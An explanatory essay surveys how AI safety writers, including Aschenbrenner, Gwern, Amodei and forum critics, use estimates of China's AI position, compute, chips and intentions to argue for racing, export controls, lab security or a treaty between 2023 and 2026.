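# How AI safety writers use assessments of China's AI standing in arguments about a race

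## What a race argument needs to know about China, and the debate before 2024

AI safety writers study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. They disagree about whether the United States should race China to build advanced AI, slow down, or seek an agreement with Beijing. Their answers depend partly on how far behind they think China is.

The race argument is the claim that one country must build advanced AI quickly because a rival will otherwise build it first. The finish line is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, or superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Written out, the argument goes like this:

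1. Whoever builds such AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals.
2. China is close enough to be first.
3. China is trying to be first.
4. A Chinese win would be much worse than an American one.
5. Therefore the United States must keep its lead or widen it.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin describes roughly this as Washington's working view, and criticises it. The policy that follows from that view is to develop AI as fast as possible at home and deny China chips and technology.

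Only the claims that China is close and that it is trying are about China's standing, while the claim about decisive advantage is about the technology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set a very high bar when he coined the term in 2014 for an advantage "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the governments it wanted there. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, uses electricity as an example. Edison got rich, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electric light. If AI turns out like that, a Chinese lead of a year would do little more than cost some American firms money.

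Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that the case for strict controls on chip sales, too, depends on superintelligence being near. Its judgement that AI progress had plateaued has held up poorly, but it is right about timing, because someone who expects AGI in fifty years can accept every alarming fact about Chinese chips and see no reason to hurry.

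Whether a Chinese win would be worse depends on governments and values, which tests of Chinese models don't measure. The conclusion also needs a premise missing from the list, that racing does more good than harm once China has reacted to it. Mateusz treats this as a separate thesis and lists what could go wrong. Both sides could cut corners on safety, the side that expects to lose could be tempted to strike first, and power at home could become concentrated in very few people. An American crash programme meant to beat a Chinese one might also provoke China into starting it.

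### Position, direction, intentions and access

Whether China is catching up or falling further behind can matter more to a race argument than the current size of the gap. A planner may worry more about a rival that is two years behind and gaining than about one that is a year behind and losing ground. According to TIME, officials in the last months of the Biden administration saw China apparently catching up, and for some of them this confirmed that chip restrictions were essential.

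A race argument also depends on China's intentions. For anyone considering a slowdown, whether China would press on if the United States held back matters more than whether it is racing today. China might have no AGI project now but start one as soon as the United States did, or it might continue at full speed whatever the United States did. Advocates of racing commonly assert that China would race anyway. Mateusz, reviewing the evidence in early 2025, found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party either way, and found that its interest was mostly in specific applications.

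A race argument also needs to account for what China can take from others. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and whoever copies the weights has the model, so one successful theft could erase a lead of any size. Fortune (2024) relayed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's complaint that American labs had very poor security, alongside the precedent of Soviet spies at Los Alamos, who helped Moscow build its own bomb quickly. Distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities, needs no break-in but gives only a partial copy. Smuggled chips help China train models of its own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says such smuggling is reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore as alleged grey markets.

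China's access to American models can reverse the conclusion of a race argument. If China can steal the weights of the best American model whenever it likes, building a better one faster only gives China a better model to steal, and the money should go into security instead.

### Why position has no single measure

Even China's position alone depends on which layer of AI we consider: compute, models or applications. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Applications are what factories, hospitals, armies and phone users do with AI.

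A later Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, puts American compute at ten times China's and equates this to a lead of about one to two years. The conversion depends on how fast compute grows. If the leader's compute multiplies by *g* each year, a tenfold gap is a lead of ln 10 / ln *g* years. That gives one year if compute grows tenfold annually and two years if it grows about 3.2-fold. If growth slowed to a doubling each year, the same tenfold gap would be a lead of more than three years.

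The post expects the advantage in compute to produce better models, because model quality depends mainly on training compute and better methods spread quickly between the countries. But a country's total compute is an imperfect guide to how much any one model gets. A country with a tenth of its rival's chips could pool them for a single training run, while the rival's companies split theirs among many projects and millions of customers.

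China can lead in some applications of AI while trailing in others. In 2023, when Chinese language models were plainly weak, a commenter on the forum LessWrong described China as far ahead of the West in facial recognition. In 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, placed Chinese companies near the frontier in some areas and behind in others, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’*.

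Most safety writers nevertheless express China's position as a number of months behind the US, usually comparing models. Suppose an American company releases a model on 1 January 2025 that scores 60% on some test, and the first Chinese model to score 60% appears on 1 September. On that test, China was eight months behind. This lag measures how long China took to match a past result. By September the best American model may score 75%, and nobody can tell from the eight-month lag how long China will need to reach that score. Another test might give a lag of four months or fourteen. Release dates also mislead if one side keeps its best models in-house for longer.

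The Chinese company Baidu demonstrated Ernie Bot in March 2023, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-4. Eva Behrens reports in *The AGI Race Between the US and China Doesn't Exist* (2023) that early users found Ernie Bot slightly worse than GPT-3, which was then almost three years old. Those impressions suggest that Baidu was close to three years behind OpenAI, if not more.

How much a lead of a given length matters also depends on how fast AI is progressing. Eight months is perhaps one product cycle at an ordinary pace, but in an intelligence explosion (the very rapid progress that could follow once AI systems do AI research themselves), it might separate a useful assistant from a superintelligence. Two writers can therefore agree on the length of a lead and disagree about whether it is comfortable.

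### One estimate, several policies

People therefore use the same gap to support opposite policies. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, took it as proof of a very competitive race and a reason for haste and lighter rules, including dropping Biden's executive order on AI. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, instead wants tighter export controls because of the danger of China getting powerful AI first. Both positions appear in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. A small gap can also support the case for a treaty. If neither side can count on winning, both have something to gain from a deal, and an agreement without China would leave out a country able to build the technology by itself.

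A large gap can support just as wide a range of conclusions. It can make people complacent about lab security and about talking to Beijing. It can also leave room for caution, because a country eighteen months ahead can use three months for testing and still be fifteen months ahead. Which conclusion people draw depends mostly on their other views, such as how likely AI is to escape human control, how bad Chinese control of it would be, and whether China would honour an agreement. Someone certain that China will race regardless may favour racing even at a high risk of disaster.

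### From the 2017 plan to the chip controls

Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Altman warned American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. A public plan to lead in AI is very different from a secret crash programme to build AGI. Such a programme would require Beijing to centralise compute, and Transformer, writing in 2026, found no concerted move to do so.

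People soon used the argument for other purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would make the US fall behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, asked the government to increase Pentagon AI spending fivefold and tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment.

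The US imposed the controls on 7 October 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called them a landmark in US–China relations. The controls stopped designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling high-end AI chips to China and restricted sales of the machines that make advanced chips. The Netherlands and Japan joined the restrictions on these machines in early 2023.

People linked to research on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, had a hand in this. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traces the key work to several people who overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and at the White House science office. Among them was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then worked at Schmidt's commission. Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on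 global catastrophes, funded CSET, as well as the RAND Corporation and a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. (It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

These links show how ideas about AGI could reach officials, but not that those ideas decided the policy. Schmidt's commission also wanted controls on equipment for military and economic reasons, and both parties in Congress welcomed the controls, as The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) notes. Transformer itself says that "short timelines" and "decisive strategic advantage" became popular ideas among policymakers after the release of ChatGPT, which came a month after the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* dates the shift earlier, to 2021 and 2022, when a general worry about the misuse of AI became a worry about China reaching AGI first. On either dating,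 the controls could appeal both to people who feared extinction and to those worried about the Chinese army.

### The arguments of 2023

By 2023, the race argument was a standard reply to proposals to regulate or pause AI. In May of that year, Altman told the Senate that regulation might slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding answered such claims in a Foreign Affairs article on the "illusion" of China's AI prowess. AI safety writers also disagreed with one another about the race argument.

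On 29 March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A year later he would write *Situational Awareness*, the best-known statement of the race argument. In the 2023 post, he complained that only about 300 people worked on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), compared with perhaps 100,000 machine learning researchers overall. He warned that if labs improvised, they could end up unsure whether a superhuman system was safe. They would then have to gamble on deploying it or hold it back when they really should deploy it, "e.g. to beat China".

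The post did not estimate China's position, but its footnotes show why a lead might matter to Aschenbrenner. He worried especially about global authoritarianism, and he thought it plausible that AI would go from human level to vastly superhuman in under a year once it could automate AI research.

One reader, apparently Norwegian, did not want to be included in that "we". The reader would rather Altman or Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had the most influence over AGI than Xi Jinping, but thought that naming a whole country as the enemy was imprecise and would feed hostility to its people. Someone replying defended the preference for AGI from the "free world", arguing that technologies carry their makers' values. The reply also cited a distinction by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, between a "competition frame", in which it matters most who builds AGI, and a "caution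 frame", in which it matters most that nobody rushes. Karnofsky warned that people drift towards the first and neglect the second. In the same thread Brian Tomasik, a writer on reducing suffering, worried that slowing American AI might help China catch up and so make a close and dangerous race more likely.

Another EA Forum user, DMMF, challenged the common claim that "If we don't build AGI, then China will", citing China's trouble getting chips and the threat that powerful AI might pose to the Communist Party's rule. Those who answered disagreed about China's intentions. One said China increasingly saw itself as the wise elder restraining a reckless America. Another, who had spent almost a decade in the country, called Beijing's talk of safe AGI "sour grapes", arguing that a government with nothing significant to deploy gives up nothing by showing restraint. This commenter distrusted Beijing's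 intentions but still thought China was well behind and unlikely to catch up quickly.

*Careless talk on US-China AI competition* criticised the tone of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter of 15 August 2023. The paper objected to coverage that stresses some truths and hides others, and so encourages a mindset of conflict.

In a LessWrong essay published on 3 June 2023, Behrens made the boldest claim about China's standing, arguing that the country had neither the resources nor the interest to reach AGI by scaling up large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. China lacked the resources, Behrens wrote, because it could no longer buy the best chips and had been failing to build a cutting-edge chip industry since the 1990s, so the gap would "only widen over time". Behrens conceded in a footnote that export controls were not yet having much effect, since Nvidia still sold China the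 H800, a chip that matched its better products in raw speed and fell short mainly in how fast chips could exchange data. China lacked the interest, in Behrens's view, because the Communist Party wanted AI it could control, and nobody could guarantee that a language model would never mention Tiananmen. Behrens therefore expected that a strong Chinese model would cause a scandal and the government would shut it down. The essay concluded that companies speeding up for fear of China should stop.

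The first commenter wrote that the essay's categorical claims read like "a sophisticated sales pitch or debater's brief". Another reader pointed out that China had built 162 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and someone replied that most of these predated the controls. The reader who raised the supercomputers agreed that America would easily win a race if both countries ran one, but expected China to go on alone if America stopped. Another objection was that sanctions that take ten years to work are little comfort to anyone who expects AGI in five.

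The essay's forecasts about models proved inaccurate. DeepSeek released R1 less than two years later, and Beijing did not shut it down. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a later post on the same forum, lists Behrens's claim among the community's bad predictions. The essay's claim about what the Chinese government wants has been much harder to settle.

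## Situational Awareness and its first critics, 2024

Aschenbrenner had worked on alignment at OpenAI before the company fired him, and by June 2024 he was setting up a firm to invest in AGI. That month he published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays predicting AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon after. Its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" deals with China.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few years in superintelligence would be worth decades of ordinary military progress. His example is the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. A country with a lead of a couple of years might even be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces, and in a fast intelligence explosion a lead of a few months might be enough. So he can worry about China without believing that it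 is ahead or even level, as long as he thinks it can get close.

### How China could catch up

Aschenbrenner judged Chinese models in 2024 to be at best comparable to those of second-tier American labs. Some, he wrote, were close copies, such as Yi-34B, which had essentially the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 with a few lines of code changed. A newer model, Yi-Large, seemed to match GPT-4 in a public ranking, but more than a year after GPT-4's release. China published more AI papers than the United States, but he could not name a key recent breakthrough from China.

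In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner warns against counting China out. He compares it to counting Google out in late 2022, just after ChatGPT appeared. Eighteen months later, Google was a serious competitor. Once the Chinese Communist Party recognizes the importance of AGI, he expects it to outbuild the United States and steal the algorithms.

Situational Awareness begins its case that China could outbuild the United States with chips. China seemed able to make them on a 7-nanometre process, roughly two generations behind the best, and the paper argues that this is good enough. Nvidia used the same process size for its A100, the chip on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4. The paper estimates that Huawei's Ascend 910B is two to three times worse per dollar than Nvidia's equivalent, and gives the arithmetic in a footnote. The 910B performed about as well as an A100 and cost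 about $17,000, while Nvidia's newer H100 was about three times as good and cost $20,000 to $25,000. China would therefore need three 910Bs, costing about $51,000, to match one H100, which is 2.0 to 2.6 times the price.

Aschenbrenner thinks China could absorb higher chip-making costs. By his figures, making a chip costs less than a fifth of what Nvidia charges for it, and chips account for 50–60% of the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing is therefore at most about 12% of the total, and tripling its cost would raise the total by about a quarter. He says China could bear even a tenfold increase, which is harder to accept, since on the same figures the total could more than double. He also admits that nobody knew how many 7-nanometre chips China could make, and that its AI chips still used Western memory.

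Leopold Aschenbrenner expects electricity to be a tighter limit than chips. A trillion-dollar training cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of American electricity production. In the previous decade, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity barely grew. This is good evidence that China can build power stations quickly, but it doesn't show that America is unable to. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said that American natural gas could power several such clusters if companies were willing to set aside their climate commitments.

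Aschenbrenner expects American labs to be well ahead on algorithms by default. Their lead might soon be as useful as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. He estimates that better algorithms make compute go about three times as far each year, so a lead of that size equals two to four years of algorithmic progress.

Aschenbrenner thought the labs would lose that edge if China stole their methods, and he considered such theft trivially easy. He told Patel that a man under indictment for stealing AI code had got it past his employer's monitoring by pasting it into Apple's Notes app and exporting it as a PDF. Without better security, he expected key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months. Later, he thought, China might steal the weights of an AI able to do AI research and use them to start its own intelligence explosion.

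Some people object that stolen methods are of little use without tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain by doing the work and can't easily write down. Aschenbrenner agrees that very large training runs require it, but says Chinese engineers already train large models and will have it. He says the algorithmic recipe, which includes things like the model's architecture, is easier to pass on, and that someone could explain it in an hour's call.

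Patel asked why engineers who could work out large-scale training couldn't work out the new methods too. Aschenbrenner said he didn't know, and cited the German bomb project. Faulty measurements had led German scientists to reject graphite for their reactors. Enrico Fermi, in America, found that graphite would work, and his colleague Leo Szilard pressed him not to publish. The Germans stayed with heavy water and fell years behind. Patel answered that several inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. A critic on the EA Forum noticed a related tension between Aschenbrenner's claim that many breakthroughs in machine learning are so simple that AI will soon make them and his expectation that China will have to steal them. Graphite shows that one secret can matter a great deal, but a tenfold or hundredfold edge would require American labs to keep many secrets for years without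 anyone abroad rediscovering them.

### The lead as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner wants a lead for safety as well as for power. He expects an intelligence explosion to raise new alignment problems, and thinks the leading project might have to stop for six months partway through, or switch much of its compute to alignment research. A country with a two-year lead could pause that long and stay ahead, provided that China couldn't copy the leading system in the meantime. If its lead were only two months, it would end the pause four months behind, so it would almost certainly not pause.

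Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty between close rivals "fanciful". In his view, the nuclear agreements of the 1980s held because they left each side with thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more would have gained little. A ban on all nuclear weapons would have been fragile, because a single bomb would have given a country that cheated enormous power. He thinks a joint pause on the verge of superintelligence would be fragile for the same reason. If a three-month lead is decisive, each side will be tempted to cheat and will expect the other to do so.

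Patel raised a point in favour of a treaty. Satellites can see a giant data centre, and unlike a submarine it can't move, so a country could detect cheating and destroy the site. Aschenbrenner saw this vulnerability as another danger, because it would tempt the losing side to strike first. He thought the United States might have to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its data centres.

Situational Awareness proposes offering China a deal once both governments can see that America is going to win. Washington would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on its compute. But the paper also says that this is when China would have most reason to attack. The offer is meant to prevent an attack, but that would require Beijing to trust a promise that the United States would soon be strong enough to break.

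### Whether the conclusion follows

Aschenbrenner had evidence of what China could do, but he was predicting that it would mobilise. He wrote that he did not know the Communist Party's intentions, and told Patel he was "really uncertain" how seriously China was taking AGI. His main reason for expecting a Chinese effort was that AI would become so impressive, and so obviously important to national power, that Beijing would have to respond. He asked Americans to plan on the assumption that it would. Preparing for a danger that is only possible is reasonable, but how much risk to run in preparing depends on how likely the danger is, and he gave no probability.

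Even if China mobilises, Aschenbrenner's case supports securing the labs more directly than it supports speed. While the labs are poorly secured, China can soon steal any American advance. If they protect their secrets, he expects an American lead of about two years, and China would need 10 to 100 times as much compute to offset the American advantage in algorithms. America would then have some time to spare. The case for haste is strongest if China can build that much compute or discover the methods itself. Aschenbrenner's priorities partly reflect this. He wants clusters on American soil and closer work with the military, but "most of all" he wants the labs locked down.

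### The national-security framing

Critics on the EA Forum objected to Aschenbrenner's treatment of AGI as a matter of national security. One counted 31 uses of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". This critic relied on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten possible threats to humanity, from nuclear weapons to the ozone hole. Sears found that the great powers failed to act together when each put its own survival first.

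The critic argued that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the situation he described. Once officials believe that national survival depends on AGI, proposing a pause or a joint project becomes very hard. A long lead would not solve this, because a government that believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to use its lead to work on safety. The United States, for example, went on to build the atomic bomb after the German project had failed. The critic also drew a different lesson from the cost of AGI. If it takes a trillion dollars, private companies may not get there without government help, and governments that never start a crash programme will have longer to negotiate.

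A reader replied that states respond to incentives as well as narratives, and that Aschenbrenner had given a reason to expect a treaty to collapse. The critic admitted missing that passage but still thought Aschenbrenner had dismissed a treaty too quickly. Sears's cases don't settle the disagreement. A technology that promises military dominance may produce both nationalist talk and failed cooperation, without one causing the other, and no country could gain a military advantage by keeping the ozone hole. Biological weapons, which Sears counts as at least a partial success, are a better precedent for the critic's view.

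### Whether announcing a race starts one

Aschenbrenner knew people in China would read him. When Patel asked about this, he called it a tough trade-off. He said people were already taking AGI seriously, and Americans had to understand the challenge before their government would act. He hoped to have more readers in America than in China. Earlier in the interview, he had said he probably wouldn't be talking about any of this if the labs were secure against ordinary economic espionage.

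The political commentator Richard Hanania warned that if American officials came to see AI mainly as a security question, Chinese officials would start to see it that way too, because governments often take their cues from one another. He pointed out that Western alarm about population growth inspired China's one-child policy. Hanania also cited China's response to gene editing. When He Jiankui produced the first gene-edited babies, Western ethicists protested and China sent him to prison for three years, even though some Westerners had predicted that a pragmatic China would engineer a generation of super-babies.

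Hanania adds that short timelines make a Chinese crash programme less likely, because a government that hasn't started has very little time left if superintelligence is two or three years away. As long as China stays uninterested, America can slow down by itself if alignment proves hard, or carry on without a rival if it proves easy. Hanania would therefore secure the labs quietly and avoid talk of national security.

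Aschenbrenner could answer that trillion-dollar clusters will alert Beijing whatever anyone writes, and that no government will pay for protection against foreign spies without a public argument first. The chip controls of 2022 had also shown Beijing how Washington thought about AI, and there is some evidence that they changed Chinese behaviour. On a podcast recorded at the end of a three-week trip to China in November 2024, the physicist Steve Hsu said many people there had told him that the controls had only helped Chinese companies. He also said the controls had made the country's chip industry work together more closely. This supports Hanania's argument that American policy can provoke a Chinese response, though a ban on chip sales is a much stronger provocation than a change of tone.

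### The commission and its Manhattan Project

These ideas already had an audience in Washington. On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published an annual report with 32 recommendations. In the first, the commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

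The commission described the two countries as "neck and neck", with the lead varying by critical technology (quoted in The Decoder, *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*). That judgement covers many technologies and doesn't establish which country is closer to AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, went further and told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI.

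A freelance journalist went through the 793-page report that day and found that it mentioned AGI only in the sections recommending the programme and gave no evidence that China was racing to build it. The journalist noted that China's 2017 plan set targets for the size of the AI industry that looked like ordinary industrial growth. The report also contained basic errors. It referred to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed, called OpenAI a model, and defined AGI both as matching human abilities and as surpassing the best human minds.

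The journalist was reminded of the "missile gap". In the late 1950s American politicians and defence officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

One reader objected that a public plan from 2017 reveals little about what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024, and that getting product names wrong has no bearing on whether AGI is near. The journalist replied that the commission's failure to produce evidence of a race was fairly convincing evidence against one. That failure would be more convincing if the commission had looked hard, but its report hardly mentions AGI outside the recommendation, which suggests that it didn't. The criticism does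 show that the commission gave Congress no good reason to believe in a Chinese race. The missile gap shows how much harm a false claim of this kind can do, but it doesn't show whether this claim is false.

The commission's vice chair, Randall Schriver, and another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, were still discussing the proposal in February 2025, when Axios interviewed them for *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025).

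### China as a fast follower

The journalist's article also prompted a long comment from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. The forum user Larks (2024) reposted almost all of it in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*. Relying on Hsu's podcast, Gwern argued that China had no Manhattan Project and no interest in an arms race. Gwern also argued that nobody there would spend a billion dollars on one training run without clear backing from the very top. In Gwern's view, China would be a fast follower, letting the Americans reach the frontier first and then copying their results at lower cost, as the carmaker BYD has done to Tesla.

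Gwern then asked advocates of racing what they would do after winning. In his scenario, America gets AGI a year before China, Xi declares an emergency, and Chinese engineers, who now know that it can be done, copy or steal what they need. America could spend the year hacking Chinese projects, threatening air strikes, selling China a licence or enjoying the economic growth, and Gwern doubted that the advocates had chosen. Aschenbrenner did plan to use the lead to get his deal. He also told Patel that America should be preparing something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, for use against a Chinese AGI project. But his plan depends on an intelligence explosion fast enough to make a year decisive. If progress is slower, China catches up before America has gained much from its lead.

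Earlier that month, *The State of Chinese AI*, by Gwern, had given a fuller account of China's weakness. Gwern guessed that mainland China had hundreds of thousands of H100s, but scattered in small lots, whereas training a frontier model requires one owner to run a great many together for three months or more. Chinese AI companies were also copying American products and selling at almost no profit, and founders had reason to fear personal liability and political trouble. Gwern argued that China would therefore match each American achievement only after the frontier had moved, and would always seem to be "just 6 months behind". Gwern called this an extreme case made for the sake of argument, admitted to knowing no Mandarin, and told readers to check it by asking whether, within 18 months, they were using a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was clearly better.

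Hsu's podcast is a poor source for the claim that China wasn't interested. Another forum user, 1a3orn, quoted the transcript in reply to Larks. Hsu had found "quiet confidence" that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI, and had described national plans to build and power data centres and make their chips domestically. Gwern had also quoted Hsu's remark about a "mafia" culture in Chinese science, but Hsu was talking about careerism among academics, chiefly in theoretical physics, and said it was spreading in the West too. He later clarified that the Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier of AI, though he thought few top government officials expected AI to bring doom or a sudden transformation.

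Hsu's evidence is limited because it comes from private conversations with unnamed investors and technologists, who are likely to be confident about the Chinese technology they fund and build. It counts against Gwern's picture of official indifference, but it is compatible with fast following, since a country that plans to copy quickly and cheaply also needs chips, power and data centres. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* later used the term in this sense, for a deliberate Chinese plan that includes catching up in chip production. A follower that prepares this way could also start racing at short notice, much as Aschenbrenner feared.

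## DeepSeek, China's intentions and the compute count, 2025

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in writing before it answers, and its results were similar to those of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model R1 is built on, at about $6 million. In the alarm that followed, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%.

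Some people concluded that the chip controls had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (29 January 2025) argues that the controls may be speeding China up, because its engineers are learning to do more with limited computing power. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published the same day, called the controls "even more existentially important" than a week earlier.

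### Amodei's case for the controls

Amodei thought DeepSeek had done roughly what the trend in costs predicted. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so matching a year-old American model should have cost about a quarter as much as the original. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as another factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. He judged V3 close to American models seven to ten months older. The $6 million covered only one training run, not the research behind it. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, worth about $1 billion, and Amodei guessed that the big American labs had only two or three times as many.

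R1 impressed him less than V3. Training models to reason was so new that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, and for a short time several companies could afford to do it well. He expected this period to end once the leading labs were spending hundreds of millions.

Amodei argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the need for chips, because companies spend the savings on smarter models. He expected that AI better than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought China could smuggle tens of thousands of chips, but that purchases worth $100 billion would be hard to hide. If the export controls held, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. Otherwise both sides would have it, and he feared that China would then pull ahead by putting more of its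 talent and industry into military uses.

A week later Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, how this fitted with his worries about safety. He agreed with opponents of American AI laws that China will jump ahead if America slows down, calling their argument "absolutely correct". He therefore wanted to hold China back, because with a two-year lead America could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe. Aschenbrenner similarly treats the lead as a safety margin, but Amodei would get much of that lead by slowing China. He was sceptical of a deal with Beijing, but said compelling evidence of a danger to every country could change that.

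Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so Amodei also had a commercial interest in the controls. The weaker part of his case is the claim that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. An anonymous writer in ChinaTalk that spring quoted one estimate that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024. Much as Gwern had guessed, they were scattered in small lots, and many sat underused. Few of them were probably as good as Nvidia's best, but this evidence suggests that no Chinese lab had a giant cluster partly because chips were scarce and partly because nobody had gathered them together.

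### What safety writers had got wrong

In *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?*, a LessWrong user accused the AI safety community of confidently underrating China and then failing to admit it. The user asked how many people had supported a pause because they thought only Western labs were serious competitors. The user quoted several people, including Connor Leahy, who campaigns against an AGI race and had said there was "no appreciable risk" from non-Western countries. Leahy replied that he had been describing the world of two years earlier, and that the race he had warned against had since begun. His reply is a fair defence of the remark as a description, but it is less help to anyone who used the remark to argue for a long pause, because that argument needs a forecast.

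The list also included the freelance journalist who had found no evidence in the congressional commission's report that China was racing. The journalist objected, having never ruled out such a race. Pressed to say what would count as racing, the journalist suggested a government gathering large amounts of compute into projects it owned or had under contract. The accuser thought this was quibbling, because China had caught up whether or not anyone called it a race.

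DeepSeek proved wrong those who thought Chinese labs couldn't build strong models. But it was still seven to ten months behind, and one company's success is poor evidence of what a government wants. The small gap was more awkward for pause advocates, since a rival that close might take the lead during a year-long one-sided pause.

The journalist's example of racing came from AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025. They assumed that China would fall behind largely because it lacked compute, and that it would put its new chips into one vast site. The site would have a tenth of the world's AI compute, about as much as a single top American lab. In the scenario, China still falls behind on software, so it steals the weights of the leading American model.

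### Whether China is racing

An anonymous writer in ChinaTalk presented the dispute over China's intentions as a dialogue between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer's best official evidence dates from spring 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, stressed the development of "artificial general intelligence". The Skeptic replies that the Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI. A few months after the Politburo's statement, an article in the party newspaper People's Daily explained the phrase as AI that can do many tasks, and said such AI was at an early stage. The industry ministry then made AGI a funding priority alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described were to have data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

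The founders of Chinese AI companies are much less ambiguous about wanting AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says "Our destination is AGI", and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI has called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, also calls AGI the company's ultimate goal, and Alibaba promised about $52 billion over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure. The Skeptic puts that at $17.5 billion a year, compared with the $77.8 billion Amazon invested in 2024. The Bank of China's AI programme was larger, at about $28 billion a year, but it also covered robots, new materials and biomanufacturing.

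After R1, Liang met Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping. The Believer takes this as a sign that the leadership was beginning to recognise AI's importance. The Skeptic points out that hardware makers got the best seats at the meeting with Xi, and that the government's work report that year promoted the use of large models in phones and computers. The writer sides with the Skeptic, especially on government policy, but warns that this could change. The signs would be a new tone in public statements and a radical centralisation of resources.

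Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reached a similar view in The Wire China later in 2025. They wrote that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods promising but probably inadequate. The government mainly wanted companies to use AI, so that the economy could depend less on cheap exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought the race to AGI was real but was between American companies.

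Transformer updated the evidence to spring 2026. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that China will "explore development paths" towards it. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which spread to everyone. Some leading Chinese scientists also doubt that bigger language models will ever produce AGI and think it will need a body. The government had still made no concerted move to centralise compute.

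Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, so that article and the Wire China essay are not independent findings. The documents are also weak evidence about secret plans, because a government that wanted to surprise its rival would leave AGI out of its published ones. The absence of a large compute project is better evidence, because gathering that many chips is expensive and hard to hide.

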